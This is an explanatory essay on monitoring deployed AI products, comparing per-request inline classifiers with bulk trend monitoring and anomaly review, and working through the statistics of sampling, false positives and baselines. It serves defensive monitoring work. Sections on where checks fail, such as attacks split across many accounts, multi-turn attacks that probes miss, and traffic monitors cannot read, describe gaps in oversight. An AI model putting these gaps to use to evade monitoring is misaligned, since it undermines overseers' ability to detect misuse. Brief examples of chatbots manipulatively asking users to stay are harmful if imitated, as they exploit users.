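# Trend monitoring and anomaly review as ways to detect misbehaviour in deployed AI products

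## What bulk monitoring adds to blocking requests one at a time

Trend monitoring and anomaly review are two ways of finding misbehaviour in an AI product by studying its traffic in bulk, after the conversations have happened. The product may be a chatbot, a coding agent or an assistant inside another company's software. Its traffic is the record of what people asked and what the model answered or did. Misbehaviour includes misuse, where a person uses the product for a purpose its rules forbid, as well as bad conduct by the model itself and faults in the product around it, such as a badly worded standing instruction.

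Companies that run these products also use *inline checks*, which automatically test one request, response or conversation while the product is serving it and can block or change it. *Trend monitoring* means tracking how often a defined behaviour occurs across the traffic, to notice when the rate changes. *Anomaly review* means searching the traffic for patterns nobody defined in advance, by grouping conversations, comparing them, or having a person or a model read them for anything wrong.

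Large developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a defence against cyber abuse that consists of a model trained to refuse, classifiers around that model, and offline detection. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using real-time classifiers alongside monitoring that looks beyond single prompts and single accounts. The vocabulary is not settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses "monitoring" for any measurement after release, which includes all three methods. It gives three purposes for monitoring: to confirm that a system works reliably in real use, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of using the system in a new setting. An inline check does little for any of these because it tests only for what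 its builders anticipated.

### One conversation, followed through

Suppose a man asks a chatbot in Portuguese to write a five-star review of a blender "as if I had owned it for a year", and the chatbot does.

The inline check runs first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic developed against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. It scores the request alone, then scores the answer in batches while the model is still producing it, reading each batch together with the conversation so far. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reuses numbers the model has already computed to answer. It takes little compute and covers all traffic. Exchanges with a high score go on to a second stage that is more accurate but takes more compute, and only that stage can stop the answer. A blender review scores near zero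 on a check for weapons and on the checks for malware or spam that a company may run beside it. If a check had fired, the product could have cut the answer off or, as Anthropic describes, added an instruction that steers the model elsewhere. The inline check can do nothing more once the man has the full text.

That night a program draws a sample of the day's conversations, and this one is in it. A judge model, which is a language model that labels conversations for a stated behaviour or for anything wrong, checks whether the assistant wrote a review of a product the user has not used, and flags this conversation. Trend monitoring adds it to a count of, say, 30 fake reviews in 10,000 conversations. The team compares this with the baseline, the rate it would expect if nothing had gone wrong, which here is 20 in 10,000. It can also break the count down by slice, a part of the traffic that shares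 a property such as language or model version, and may find that the whole increase comes from conversations in Portuguese. The review is already on a shop's website, but the team can still find out what changed.

A week later, in anomaly review, a clustering program groups the conversation with 400 others from 70 accounts. All of them praise the same brand in much the same words. Nobody had written a rule about that brand or wording, or asked a judge model about it. An analyst reads some of the conversations, investigates the accounts and suspends them. The company may then add an inline check that refuses similar requests.

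### Four measures

To compare these methods one needs to know how often each of them is right, and four numbers serve for that. Take 1,000 conversations, ten of which contain a fake review, and a judge model that flags 20. (A flag is the mark that a check or judge model puts on a conversation, account or session it scores as suspicious.)

| | Fake review | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
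| Not flagged | 2 | 978 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of conversations that contain the misbehaviour, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of those conversations that the judge flags, here 8 in 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that do contain misbehaviour, here 8 in 20, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the judge flags, here 12 in 990, or about 1.2%. The judge flagged 2% of the traffic, twice the prevalence, so the share of conversations flagged is a poor estimate of prevalence.

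Filling in the whole table requires reading all 1,000 conversations. A company normally knows only the top row and has to estimate the rest, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference labels among the main barriers to monitoring. This affects recall most. The trade news site SecurityBrief reports OpenAI's claim that the monitor for its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is perfect recall on the cases people noticed, but the claim includes no figure for the cases they missed.

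Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If fake reviews were a hundred times rarer, at 1 in 10,000, a million conversations would contain 100 of them. An equally accurate judge would flag 80 of those along with about 12,100 harmless conversations, and precision would drop from 40% to under 1%. Rates that low do occur in practice. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of coding sessions, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. If a company used the judge to block answers, it would turn away about 150 harmless conversations for every fake review it stopped. If it used the same judge to choose conversations for a second look, it would have about 12,200 to review but would not refuse any users.

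### Prevention against hindsight

This arithmetic explains much about how developers build inline checks. The check has to reach a verdict from one context, within the time a user will wait and at a cost the company can bear on every request, and it must rarely flag ordinary users by mistake. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's earlier version, reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues regard that rate and a 23% increase in computing cost as obstacles to deploying the system. When they ran their newer version on live traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million conversations, compared with 3,800 per million for the earlier version.

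*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the checks now running in Google's Gemini models. To set the threshold at which a probe fires, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns. The researchers deliberately made these test sets differ from the training data, so the figures are not miss rates on live traffic. Some of the misses result from the choice of threshold, since a lower one would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate coding requests.

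Kramár and colleagues note that using a language model of comparable ability to check every interaction could also double the cost of running the product. They found that a cascade did better, with a probe handling the clear cases and passing only the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model.

Bulk review avoids most of these limits. A judge model can spend minutes on one conversation, review a sample instead of everything, and compare a conversation with ten thousand others. If someone thinks of a new question in June, the team can search May's conversations for the answer, provided the company still has them. If a person checks each flag before anyone acts on it, a false flag only takes up the reviewer's time.

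Bulk monitoring detects misbehaviour only after it has happened. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's reviewers use reports on each account's activity. Confirmed abuse leads to a warning or a ban, and the accumulated cases help the company decide where it needs new automatic checks. These responses help prevent later harm but don't undo the harm already done. SecurityBrief notes that OpenAI's monitor also works after the fact, but that a faster version might eventually check an agent's actions before it takes them. It would then be an inline check and, like any inline check, would need to avoid false alarms.

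### Five kinds of misbehaviour that inline checks tend to miss

Better tuning would help inline checks catch some of the misbehaviour they miss. It would not help much with most of the kinds below, because the evidence lies outside the one conversation each check covers. The examples are invented.

Some acts are spread over many requests or accounts.

Suppose sixty new accounts each ask for one cheerful comment about the same candidate for mayor. Together the comments fake a popular movement, even though each one is unobjectionable by itself.

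An inline check scores each exchange separately, so it raises no alarm when sixty exchanges each score near zero, even if together they amount to misuse. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which presents Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic, reports a real network of accounts that mass-produced search-engine keywords, though no single conversation broke the rules. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated traffic that a stateful monitor, which evaluates each new request together with earlier ones, possibly from other accounts, can narrow this gap.

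Other conduct is harmless once and harmful when frequent.

Bulk monitoring can detect problems that are not visible in any single request. For example, a shopping assistant might recommend a certain kettle to a customer who wants something cheap. That recommendation looks reasonable on its own, but a review of many conversations could show that the assistant recommends the same kettle to nine customers in ten, whatever they want.

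Some faults show only in how often something happens across many conversations, and they need not involve a plan or a culprit. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who has an AI agent click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site's design or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single click does not show which. Rao and colleagues cite a harder problem from the literature on incident reports, which is that a harm may be spread over thousands of people and be unobservable in any one of them. The behaviour need not be sinister. In a case described later, a chatbot used goblin metaphors in a growing share of its answers. One such metaphor would have seemed like a joke, but the increase meant that something had changed.

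Then there is behaviour that no rule names.

A landlord pastes applicants' emails into an AI assistant and asks which of the women are probably pregnant. The product's checks cover weapons, malware and fraud, so they don't block the request, and the assistant answers it.

Developers usually train a classifier on a fixed list of harms, so a lack of flags is not evidence that other harms are absent. Sumers and colleagues also gave their summarising model a list, but told it to report overtly harmful use even if the list did not describe it. The model flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. This is encouraging, but it is only an anecdote, and the post does not say how many unlisted harms went unreported.

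A regression is a decline in a product's quality or behaviour caused by the company's own changes to the model, its instructions or its infrastructure.

After an update, a pharmacy's assistant stops reminding parents to work out a child's dose by weight. Each answer is still polite, relevant and free of forbidden content.

An inline check compares an answer with a rule. To find the missing reminder, someone has to compare this week's answers with last week's. They need a record of last week's answers and some idea of how much answers vary anyway. The practitioners Rao and colleagues consulted described both baselines and detecting gradual drift as unsolved problems.

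Last come the errors of the inline check itself.

When a check for leaked personal data wrongly blocks a nurse who wants help with her own CV, the company's statistics count the mistake as a successful block.

Finding a classifier's mistakes takes a second assessment of the same traffic, because a count of blocked requests doesn't separate right blocks from wrong ones. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate conversations for concern and compared its ratings, group by group, with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers were flagging job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation. The comparison assumes the language model is correct, which is safer when choosing what to inspect than when deciding which system was right.

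### The request that has to be stopped when it is made

Bulk review can't replace blocking, because it can miss a single harmful request or find it too late. Suppose one person asks, once, for workable instructions for a nerve agent, and the model provides them. One conversation among millions would not noticeably change a trend. Grouping similar conversations would not reveal it either. Tamkin and colleagues say their method is not useful for a single example of extreme misuse, because it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. A judge model that read every conversation overnight might well catch this one, but by morning the person would have had the instructions for hours. Overnight review would also be too late to stop an agent that is about to delete a database or break into a network. Brown and colleagues say that cyberattacks must be detected in real time or they will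 succeed.

So it makes sense that the most elaborate inline checks cover subjects where even one successful request is unacceptable. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their final system for more than 1,700 hours, using eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No attacker found a method that got answers to all eight as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence that such checks work against one family of harms, though attackers with more time or better methods might do better. If a dangerous request gets through, bulk review may still find the gap so that the company can close it. Closing it prevents most of the harm from spam, where the next thousand messages matter more than the first, but may prevent very little of the harm from a weapon.

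## Sampling the traffic and estimating how often a misbehaviour occurs

Trend monitoring starts from a rate, such as the 30 fake reviews in 10,000 conversations from the earlier example. To calculate it, the team had to decide what to count, what to divide by and which conversations to look at. Changing any of these decisions can change the rate even when the product's behaviour stays the same.

### What to count, and out of how many

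The rate of a misbehaviour can depend on whether the unit counted is a response, a conversation, an account or an agent session. An agent session is one run of a model that works through a task in steps, for example by running commands and editing files. In a sample of 1,000 conversations with ten responses each, a chatbot might claim to have had a childhood in 100 responses, or 1% of them. The claims affect 10% of conversations if each is in a different conversation, but 1% if they are all in the same ten.

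Cases of misbehaviour tend to cluster. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or asking a user to stay for the chatbot's own sake. The researchers ran their detector on 705 conversations from a study of delusion-linked chatbot use. After finding a behaviour in one response, the detector was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to find it in the next. The behaviours may cluster less in ordinary chats. The researchers label each response separately because developers can change how a chatbot responds. They then look at how the labels accumulate, because one affectionate sentence is little evidence on its own.

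When faults bunch within conversations, a sample is also less informative than the same number of independent responses. If a fault in one response always appeared in every other response in that conversation, 10,000 responses from 1,000 conversations would give no more information than 1,000 responses from separate conversations.

Counting by account can also give a very different rate. Suppose 1,000 accounts hold 10,000 conversations, and one account uses 500 of them to write scam messages. The misuse makes up 5% of conversations but involves only 0.1% of accounts. A team would use the share of conversations to estimate how much scam text the product writes and the share of accounts to estimate how many customers are scammers.

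The share of agent sessions that contain a misbehaviour can rise simply because sessions get longer. If an agent does something harmful in one step out of 10,000, about 1% of sessions with 100 steps will contain a harmful step. After an upgrade that lets the agent work for 300 steps, about 3% will, though the agent is no worse at any given step. Rates also have to be in the same unit to be compared. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how OpenAI forecasts failure rates by having a new model rewrite one response in each old conversation, so the natural figure to compare with the forecast after release is the failure rate per response.

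The denominator should include only the cases in which the misbehaviour could have happened. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant that stopped reminding parents to work out a dose by weight has a million conversations a week. In the first week, 10,000 of them concern a child's dose, and 500 of those lack the reminder. In the second week, only 5,000 concern a child's dose, and 500 of those lack it. The rate is 0.05% of all conversations in both weeks, but among conversations about a child's dose it doubles from 5% to 10%.

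Teams must also decide whether the denominator includes requests that an inline check blocked, and whether to exclude automatic retries and employees' own tests. The tests matter a good deal when the events are rare, as they did in OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents.

A rate for the whole product can hide a change in one slice of the traffic, so the team has to store the properties that define slices with each sampled conversation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Pinterest has used it for over a year to estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks the site's rules. It counts views because one post may get a million of them and another none. The system draws one sample a day and stores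 how many views each item got from each country and each part of the site. Analysts can then break the figure down in ways nobody planned, without drawing a new sample.

For a chatbot, the equivalent list would include the versions of the model and its standing instructions, the language, the platform and product settings such as a chosen personality. It should also include the versions of the inline check and the judge model, because a change in either can look like a change in the chatbot's behaviour. Pinterest stores the versions of its policy, labelling instructions and labelling model for the same reason.

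### Signals and their biases

User complaints take almost no effort to collect, and they come from people who noticed that something was wrong. They are therefore useful for detecting regressions, such as a coding assistant that suddenly starts breaking files. They are much less useful for detecting misuse, because someone who asks for a fake blender review and gets it has little reason to complain. Dobi and colleagues describe the same problem on Pinterest, where some users don't report content they went looking for. They also note that rare categories draw too few reports to track, and the prevalence they measure correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

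Ratings, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, come from users who choose to click, and they measure satisfaction, so a user may well reward a flattering answer. Users' next messages can be more informative. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to examine these replies for signs that the product did something wrong. This method depends on the user noticing the problem, so it may miss a confident wrong answer that the user believes.

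A count of refusals can rise because more people ask for forbidden help or because a new model version is more cautious. It also leaves out the attempts that succeeded.

Flags from inline checks are easy to count because the checks already run on every request, but the count depends on the threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the number of flags rises even if the misbehaviour is no more common. Pinterest avoids this by using its enforcement models' scores only to decide which items to sample, while a separate language model assigns the labels used in the estimate.

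Counting words is cruder, but a program can search every conversation the company is allowed to process, so there is no sampling error, and anyone can check the result. If a model starts overusing "goblin" as a metaphor, a team that counts the word will see an increase on the day it begins. However, the count will also include fantasy games that mention goblins, and it will miss the same metaphor in Turkish.

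Judge labels come closest to the behaviour itself, since a judge model can consider meaning and context, but they still depend heavily on the detector. Akpinar and colleagues ran four detectors on the same 10,066 responses from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The share of responses flagged for at least one of the eight behaviours ranged from 0.4% for a language model acting as judge to 3.8% for a small neural network. A team that switched between these two detectors would see the measured rate change almost tenfold even if the traffic stayed the same.

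One of those four figures is also hard to understand. A cascade, which counts a response only if both a low-compute classifier and the judge flag it, flagged 1.5%. By that definition, it should not flag more than the judge alone.

The judge and the classifiers also disagreed about role-play. On chats with Replika, a companion chatbot, the judge marked 26.7% of responses as claims to have a physical body. Over three quarters of those responses contained stage directions between asterisks, a convention of role-play. The researchers leave open whether the judge correctly marked real claims that the classifiers missed or mislabelled fiction as real claims. A larger sample would not settle this, because the answer depends on whether role-play counts under the definition.

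### Traffic the team cannot read

A sample can represent only the traffic that a company is allowed to keep and examine, and for business customers the terms of service set that limit. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, says it monitors that service for abuse in several steps. Classifiers score prompts and answers for harmful content, and a second system scores each customer's pattern of use, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it looks intentional. A language model may then review a sample of what these systems flagged. If that review is too uncertain in a complicated case, or is not available, an authorised employee may read the text.

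Microsoft customers with highly confidential material can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", under which no employee reads their conversations. Microsoft warns them that detection may then be less accurate. Its newer privacy page, for models on its Foundry platform, still describes analysis for harmful content and patterns of abuse, and managed customers can still apply to modify it. For preview versions of its AI services, Microsoft reserves the right to store inputs and outputs and to have staff review whatever its automated systems flag.

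The retention period is less certain. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a thread on Microsoft's question forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that the company's privacy page no longer mentioned the 30-day period it had previously stated. Singh (2025), a Microsoft moderator, replied that the service still kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and kept none for customers with modified monitoring. This reply dates from February 2025 and is weaker evidence than a published term.

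Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy covers the Gemini API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Google keeps prompts, added context and outputs for 55 days. Automated systems scan for violations of its rules, and authorised staff may review a project that repeatedly looks suspicious. The policy lists no exemptions. It restricts the logged data to policy enforcement, which on a strict reading might rule out using the data to check whether Gemini's behaviour had got worse.

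Under both companies' terms, human reviewers mostly review material that an automated system has already flagged. This suits enforcement, which requires deciding whether a particular customer broke the rules, but it is a poor basis for estimating prevalence because conversations the system didn't flag go largely unchecked.

OpenAI offers some API customers Zero Data Retention, which leaves even less to study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) explains that the company does not keep these customers' prompts or responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Its existing safeguards assess each of these requests separately.

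In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it planned to start rolling out in September. The system would look for patterns across related requests while the content stayed on the customer's infrastructure or in encrypted storage whose keys the customer held. OpenAI would receive a signal indicating the type of activity, but not the text. These signals could restore some of the missing counts, but OpenAI's staff would not be able to read the flagged conversations to check whether the signals were right, so they would depend on what customers chose to share.

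Excluding some traffic from review can change the estimate substantially. If a company can examine 70% of its traffic and finds a prevalence of 0.02% there, the estimate holds for all traffic only if the remaining 30% is similar. If the prevalence in that 30% is 0.1%, the overall prevalence is 0.044%, more than double the measured figure. The two parts are likely to differ in some way, because the customers who ask for these exemptions do unusually sensitive work. A hospital, for example, may have fewer scammers than the general public but far more conversations in which a wrong dose would matter.

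Exclusions can also make the measured rate change when the model's behaviour hasn't. Suppose the readable traffic is 10 million conversations with 2,000 cases, or 0.02%. A large customer with 2 million conversations and no cases then moves to zero retention, so the team can no longer read its conversations. The 2,000 cases are now out of 8 million, and the measured rate rises by a quarter to 0.025%. A team should therefore publish every rate with the share of traffic it could examine. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in "most" but not all internal and external settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

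Deletion dates similarly limit what a team can learn from past traffic. Once conversations are deleted after 55 days, the team can no longer use them to answer new questions and can compare only the counts it saved.

Public conversations used as a substitute for current private traffic may show different failures, or the same failures at different rates. OpenAI ran an experiment with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat and cautioned that people had volunteered those chats, so sensitive uses are probably under-represented, and that the way people use AI has changed a lot in the past few years.

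### A uniform sample and the rule of three

In a uniform sample, every readable conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of sampled conversations with misbehaviour estimates the share in the traffic without further correction. But when misbehaviour is rare, nearly all the labelling effort goes into harmless conversations. If 0.01% of conversations contain misbehaviour, a sample of 100,000 should contain about ten cases, but could easily contain five or sixteen by chance.

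For rare events, Dobi and colleagues approximate the 95% margin of error as 1.96 × √(prevalence ÷ sample size), which here gives an estimate of 0.01% plus or minus 0.006%. To get the margin down to a tenth of the prevalence, the team would have to label about 3.8 million conversations a day. Labelling by language model has made large samples much more affordable (at Pinterest it cost less than a tenth as much as human review), but that is still a lot of labelling for one behaviour.

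If a sample contains no cases, the behaviour may still occur, but the team can put an upper bound on its prevalence. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance that *n* independently chosen conversations include no case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, finding no cases in 100,000 conversations puts the 95% upper bound on prevalence near 0.003%. If the prevalence were higher than that, more than 95% of samples of this size would contain at least one case.

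On a product with 10 million conversations a day, 0.003% is 300 conversations. That may be reassuringly few for rude jokes, but not for instructions on making a weapon. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* notes more generally that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur.

The bound also rises if its assumptions fail. If the judge catches only 90% of cases, the bound is about 0.0033%. If the 100,000 items are responses from 10,000 conversations, and a fault always affects every response in its conversation, the effective sample is 10,000 and the bound is 0.03%.

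Estimates are least precise for small slices of the traffic. If 1,000 conversations in a sample of 100,000 are in Portuguese, finding no cases among them only shows that the prevalence in Portuguese is probably below 0.3%. A team that is particularly worried about one language or product setting would do better to draw a separate, larger sample from it.

### Sampling where the trouble is likely

Targeted sampling labels a larger share of the conversations that an easily computed signal marks as risky. Suppose a classifier gives a high score to 10,000 of a million conversations, and 400 of those contain a fake review. The other 990,000 conversations contain 198 more. A uniform sample of 10,000 would contain about six cases. A team that instead samples 5,000 conversations from each group should find about 200 cases in the high-scoring group and one in the rest.

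That sample is far better for studying what the fake reviews look like, but it needs correcting before it can be used to estimate prevalence, since 201 cases in 10,000 is 2%, more than thirty times the true rate. Inverse-probability weighting makes the correction by weighting each conversation by one divided by its chance of selection. That chance was one in two in the high-scoring group and one in 198 in the low-scoring group, so each case counts as 2 in the first and 198 in the second. The estimate is 200 × 2 + 1 × 198 = 598 cases in a million, which matches the true rate of 0.06%.

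The estimate is also rather fragile, because a third of it comes from the one case found among the 5,000 low-scoring conversations. If the team had found no case there, the estimate would have been 400, and with two cases it would have been 796.

Pinterest uses a smoother version, in which the chance of selection varies from item to item. Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight

*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε)

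where *C* is the number of views and *s* is the risk score from an existing safety model. The exponent ν controls how strongly the sampling favours items with many views, and γ how strongly it favours items with high scores. An item's chance *p* of being the next one drawn is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. With *Y* equal to 1 for an item that breaks the rules and 0 for one that does not, the estimate of prevalence is

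Σ(*C* × *Y* ÷ *p*) ÷ Σ(*C* ÷ *p*)

added up over the sampled items. A product that counts conversations can simply set *C* to 1. The small constant ε matters more than it looks. It gives even an item with the lowest score some chance of selection, and without that chance no amount of reweighting could bring such items back into the estimate. (Conversations under zero retention are in exactly that position.)

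In production, the targeted samples contained between 6 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In tests on synthetic data with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to only about 8% of the nominal size because a few items carried enormous weights. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Relying heavily on the risk score thus makes the estimate fragile again, as in the fake-review example, and the researchers advise using the smallest γ that yields enough positive cases.

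They then deliberately made the risk score worse. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%. This is useful for trend monitoring because an ageing risk score makes the estimated rate less certain but does not push it up or down.

A cheaper approach is to use the classifier as a gate instead of a weight, so that the judge model labels only responses that reach a threshold. Akpinar and colleagues tested such a cascade on WildChat and cut calls to the judge by 97.1%. However, the judge can't correct what the gate missed. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that checking only flagged responses allows an estimate of precision, but not of recall or prevalence. If the team also sent the judge a small random sample of the rejected responses, every response would again have some chance of a label, and the team could weight the results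 as above.

OpenAI's LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) has similar components. OpenAI's alignment research blog describes it as a combination of logistic classifiers and reasoning models that finds "high-value data" for evaluating safety. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a probability, and running it on millions of conversations takes very little compute. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so it uses far more compute but judges more carefully.

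The word "recursively" suggests a loop in which the reasoning model labels a first batch, the classifier learns from those labels and picks similar conversations, and the reasoning model labels those in turn. This should collect examples of a rare failure much faster than uniform sampling does. However, the raw counts would not measure how common the failure is, because each round deliberately moves the sample further from ordinary traffic. To estimate a rate as well, the team would have to record each conversation's chance of selection and ensure that conversations unlike any failure found so far could still be selected.

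*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the same statistical idea to a single question put to a model. The model's answers vary between attempts, and one in a million may be harmful. The method, importance sampling, makes harmful answers more common in the sample, then gives them less weight to correct for this. It takes far fewer attempts than asking the same question millions of times.

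### When most flags are false

All of these estimates treat the judge's labels as correct. For rare misbehaviour, small errors in the labels can matter more than the size or design of the sample.

Suppose a judge model reviews all 10 million of a product's conversations. The misbehaviour occurs in 0.01% of them, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
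|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 900 in 10,899, or about 8%. The judge flags 0.109% of conversations, almost eleven times the true prevalence.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the flags. The share of traffic flagged is made up of real cases that the judge caught and harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake:

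flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.10899% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.01%. This is the correct rate, even though more than nine-tenths of the flags are wrong.

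This correction works only while the judge's error rates stay constant. If the false positive rate drifts from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because a new horror film has people discussing murders with the chatbot or because the judge's supplier has updated it, the judge wrongly flags one more harmless conversation in every 10,000. Total flags rise from 10,899 to about 11,899. The team, still assuming a rate of 0.1%, calculates (0.11899% − 0.1%) ÷ 0.899 and gets 0.021%. Its estimate has doubled, although the misbehaviour is no more common than before. A drift to 0.09% would instead produce an estimate slightly below zero, which is impossible and would alert the team to the error.

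A change in recall affects the estimate much less than a change in the false positive rate. If recall dropped from 90% to 80%, the same calculation would give 0.0089% instead of 0.01%. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the algebra, and when they tune the instructions for Pinterest's labelling model, they try to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. They suggest applying the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example here it is over nine-tenths, so the correction is necessary but very sensitive to errors in the false positive rate.

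People would have to check about 380,000 harmless conversations to measure the false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, and they would have to repeat this whenever the judge or the traffic changed.

Reviewing the flagged conversations takes far less work. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of the 10,899 flags, they should find about 83 real cases, which implies roughly 900 among all the flags, give or take a fifth. After the false-positive rate drifts to 0.11%, they would find about 76 in 1,000, and 7.6% of 11,899 is again about 900. The extra false flags don't inflate the estimate because reviewers identify them as false. To estimate the true prevalence, the team also needs to know the recall, which it can't learn from the flags because they don't include the missed cases. The 100 missed cases are among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, about one in 100,000, so a random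 check of a few thousand would very probably find none. The team therefore usually has to estimate recall from labelled test cases or a targeted sample, and test cases may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

When the measured rate jumps at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues rerun the labelling on the same items and send the violations that most influence the estimate to human experts before anyone accepts the change as real. They also have people check a random part of each day's sample, drawn with the same unequal chances as the sample itself, because risky content may be harder to label than ordinary content and a test set chosen for convenience would misstate the errors. In many policy areas, they report, labelling problems and shifts in what people post cause more of the day-to-day movement than sampling error does, and a larger sample does not reduce either.

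## Setting an expected rate and deciding when to raise an alarm

In the earlier example, a team found 30 fake reviews in 10,000 conversations where it expected 20. Chance may explain this 50% increase. If the true rate is still 20 in 10,000, the sample will contain 30 or more about one night in 46. Before the team raises an alarm, it needs to know where the figure of 20 came from and how much the count varies around it when nothing is wrong.

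Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats deciding when to raise an alarm as change-point detection. The monitor scores each interaction and raises an alarm when a statistic computed from the scores over time passes a threshold. The team sets the threshold so that false alarms are rare while the system's behaviour is unchanged. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

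A team can take its baseline from the product's recent history, from a group of users kept on the old version, or from a forecast made before release.

### Recent history and the old version

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes two ways to use history. A team can compare the current period with the one just before it, or with a fixed reference recorded at the start. The choice matters most for slow changes. Suppose a team finds about 100 fake reviews a day and the rate grows by 2% a day. A comparison with the day before has to detect two extra cases, but chance alone typically changes the count by about 14 from one day to the next. No alarm sounds, although the rate doubles in five weeks. A comparison with a fixed reference would show the doubling.

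However, a fixed reference goes out of date as users arrive with new purposes and the company adds features, and after a year it no longer describes the current product. Xie cites work on groups of AI agents which found that fixed baselines may be inadequate when the agents learn or their inputs adapt to them. A rolling average of the last 28 days is a compromise, but a lasting fault gradually shifts the average. After four weeks, the average consists entirely of faulty days and the alarm stops, unless the team excludes days under investigation.

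Past rates can also vary when no new model is released. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the median category, the rate varied more within the life of one model than it changed from one model to the next, although the change between models was larger for the categories that changed most. OpenAI also updated the standing instructions between model releases, which may have caused some of the variation within a model's life.

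Keeping some users on the old version helps separate the new version's effects from those of outside events. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, describes this method as A/B testing, in which two versions run side by side under real conditions. Both groups are exposed to the same weekends and news, and the same judge model labels their conversations, so a difference between them probably comes from the new version. This works best if the company assigns users at random, because users who choose the new version themselves may differ from the rest in other ways.

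This comparison is less sensitive than one against a known rate, because the old version's count also varies by chance. Say the team samples 50,000 conversations from each group and finds 100 fake reviews under the old version and 130 under the new. The standard error of the difference is √(100 + 130), or about 15, so the gap of 30 is two standard errors. If the expected count were known to be exactly 100, then 130 would be three standard deviations above it. With two groups, the new version would need about 147 fake reviews to give equally strong evidence.

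A staged release gives a similar comparison for a limited time. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other sites, compares each new model with the previous one at every stage of its release, separately for many segments of traffic (Means, *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection*). In one incident, its bot detector began to mistake people on home internet connections for bots during a software release. The engineers didn't know at first whether the release was to blame. Then they saw accuracy falling in one group of data centres after another, in the same order as the release, and reversed the change before it reached most of the data centres.

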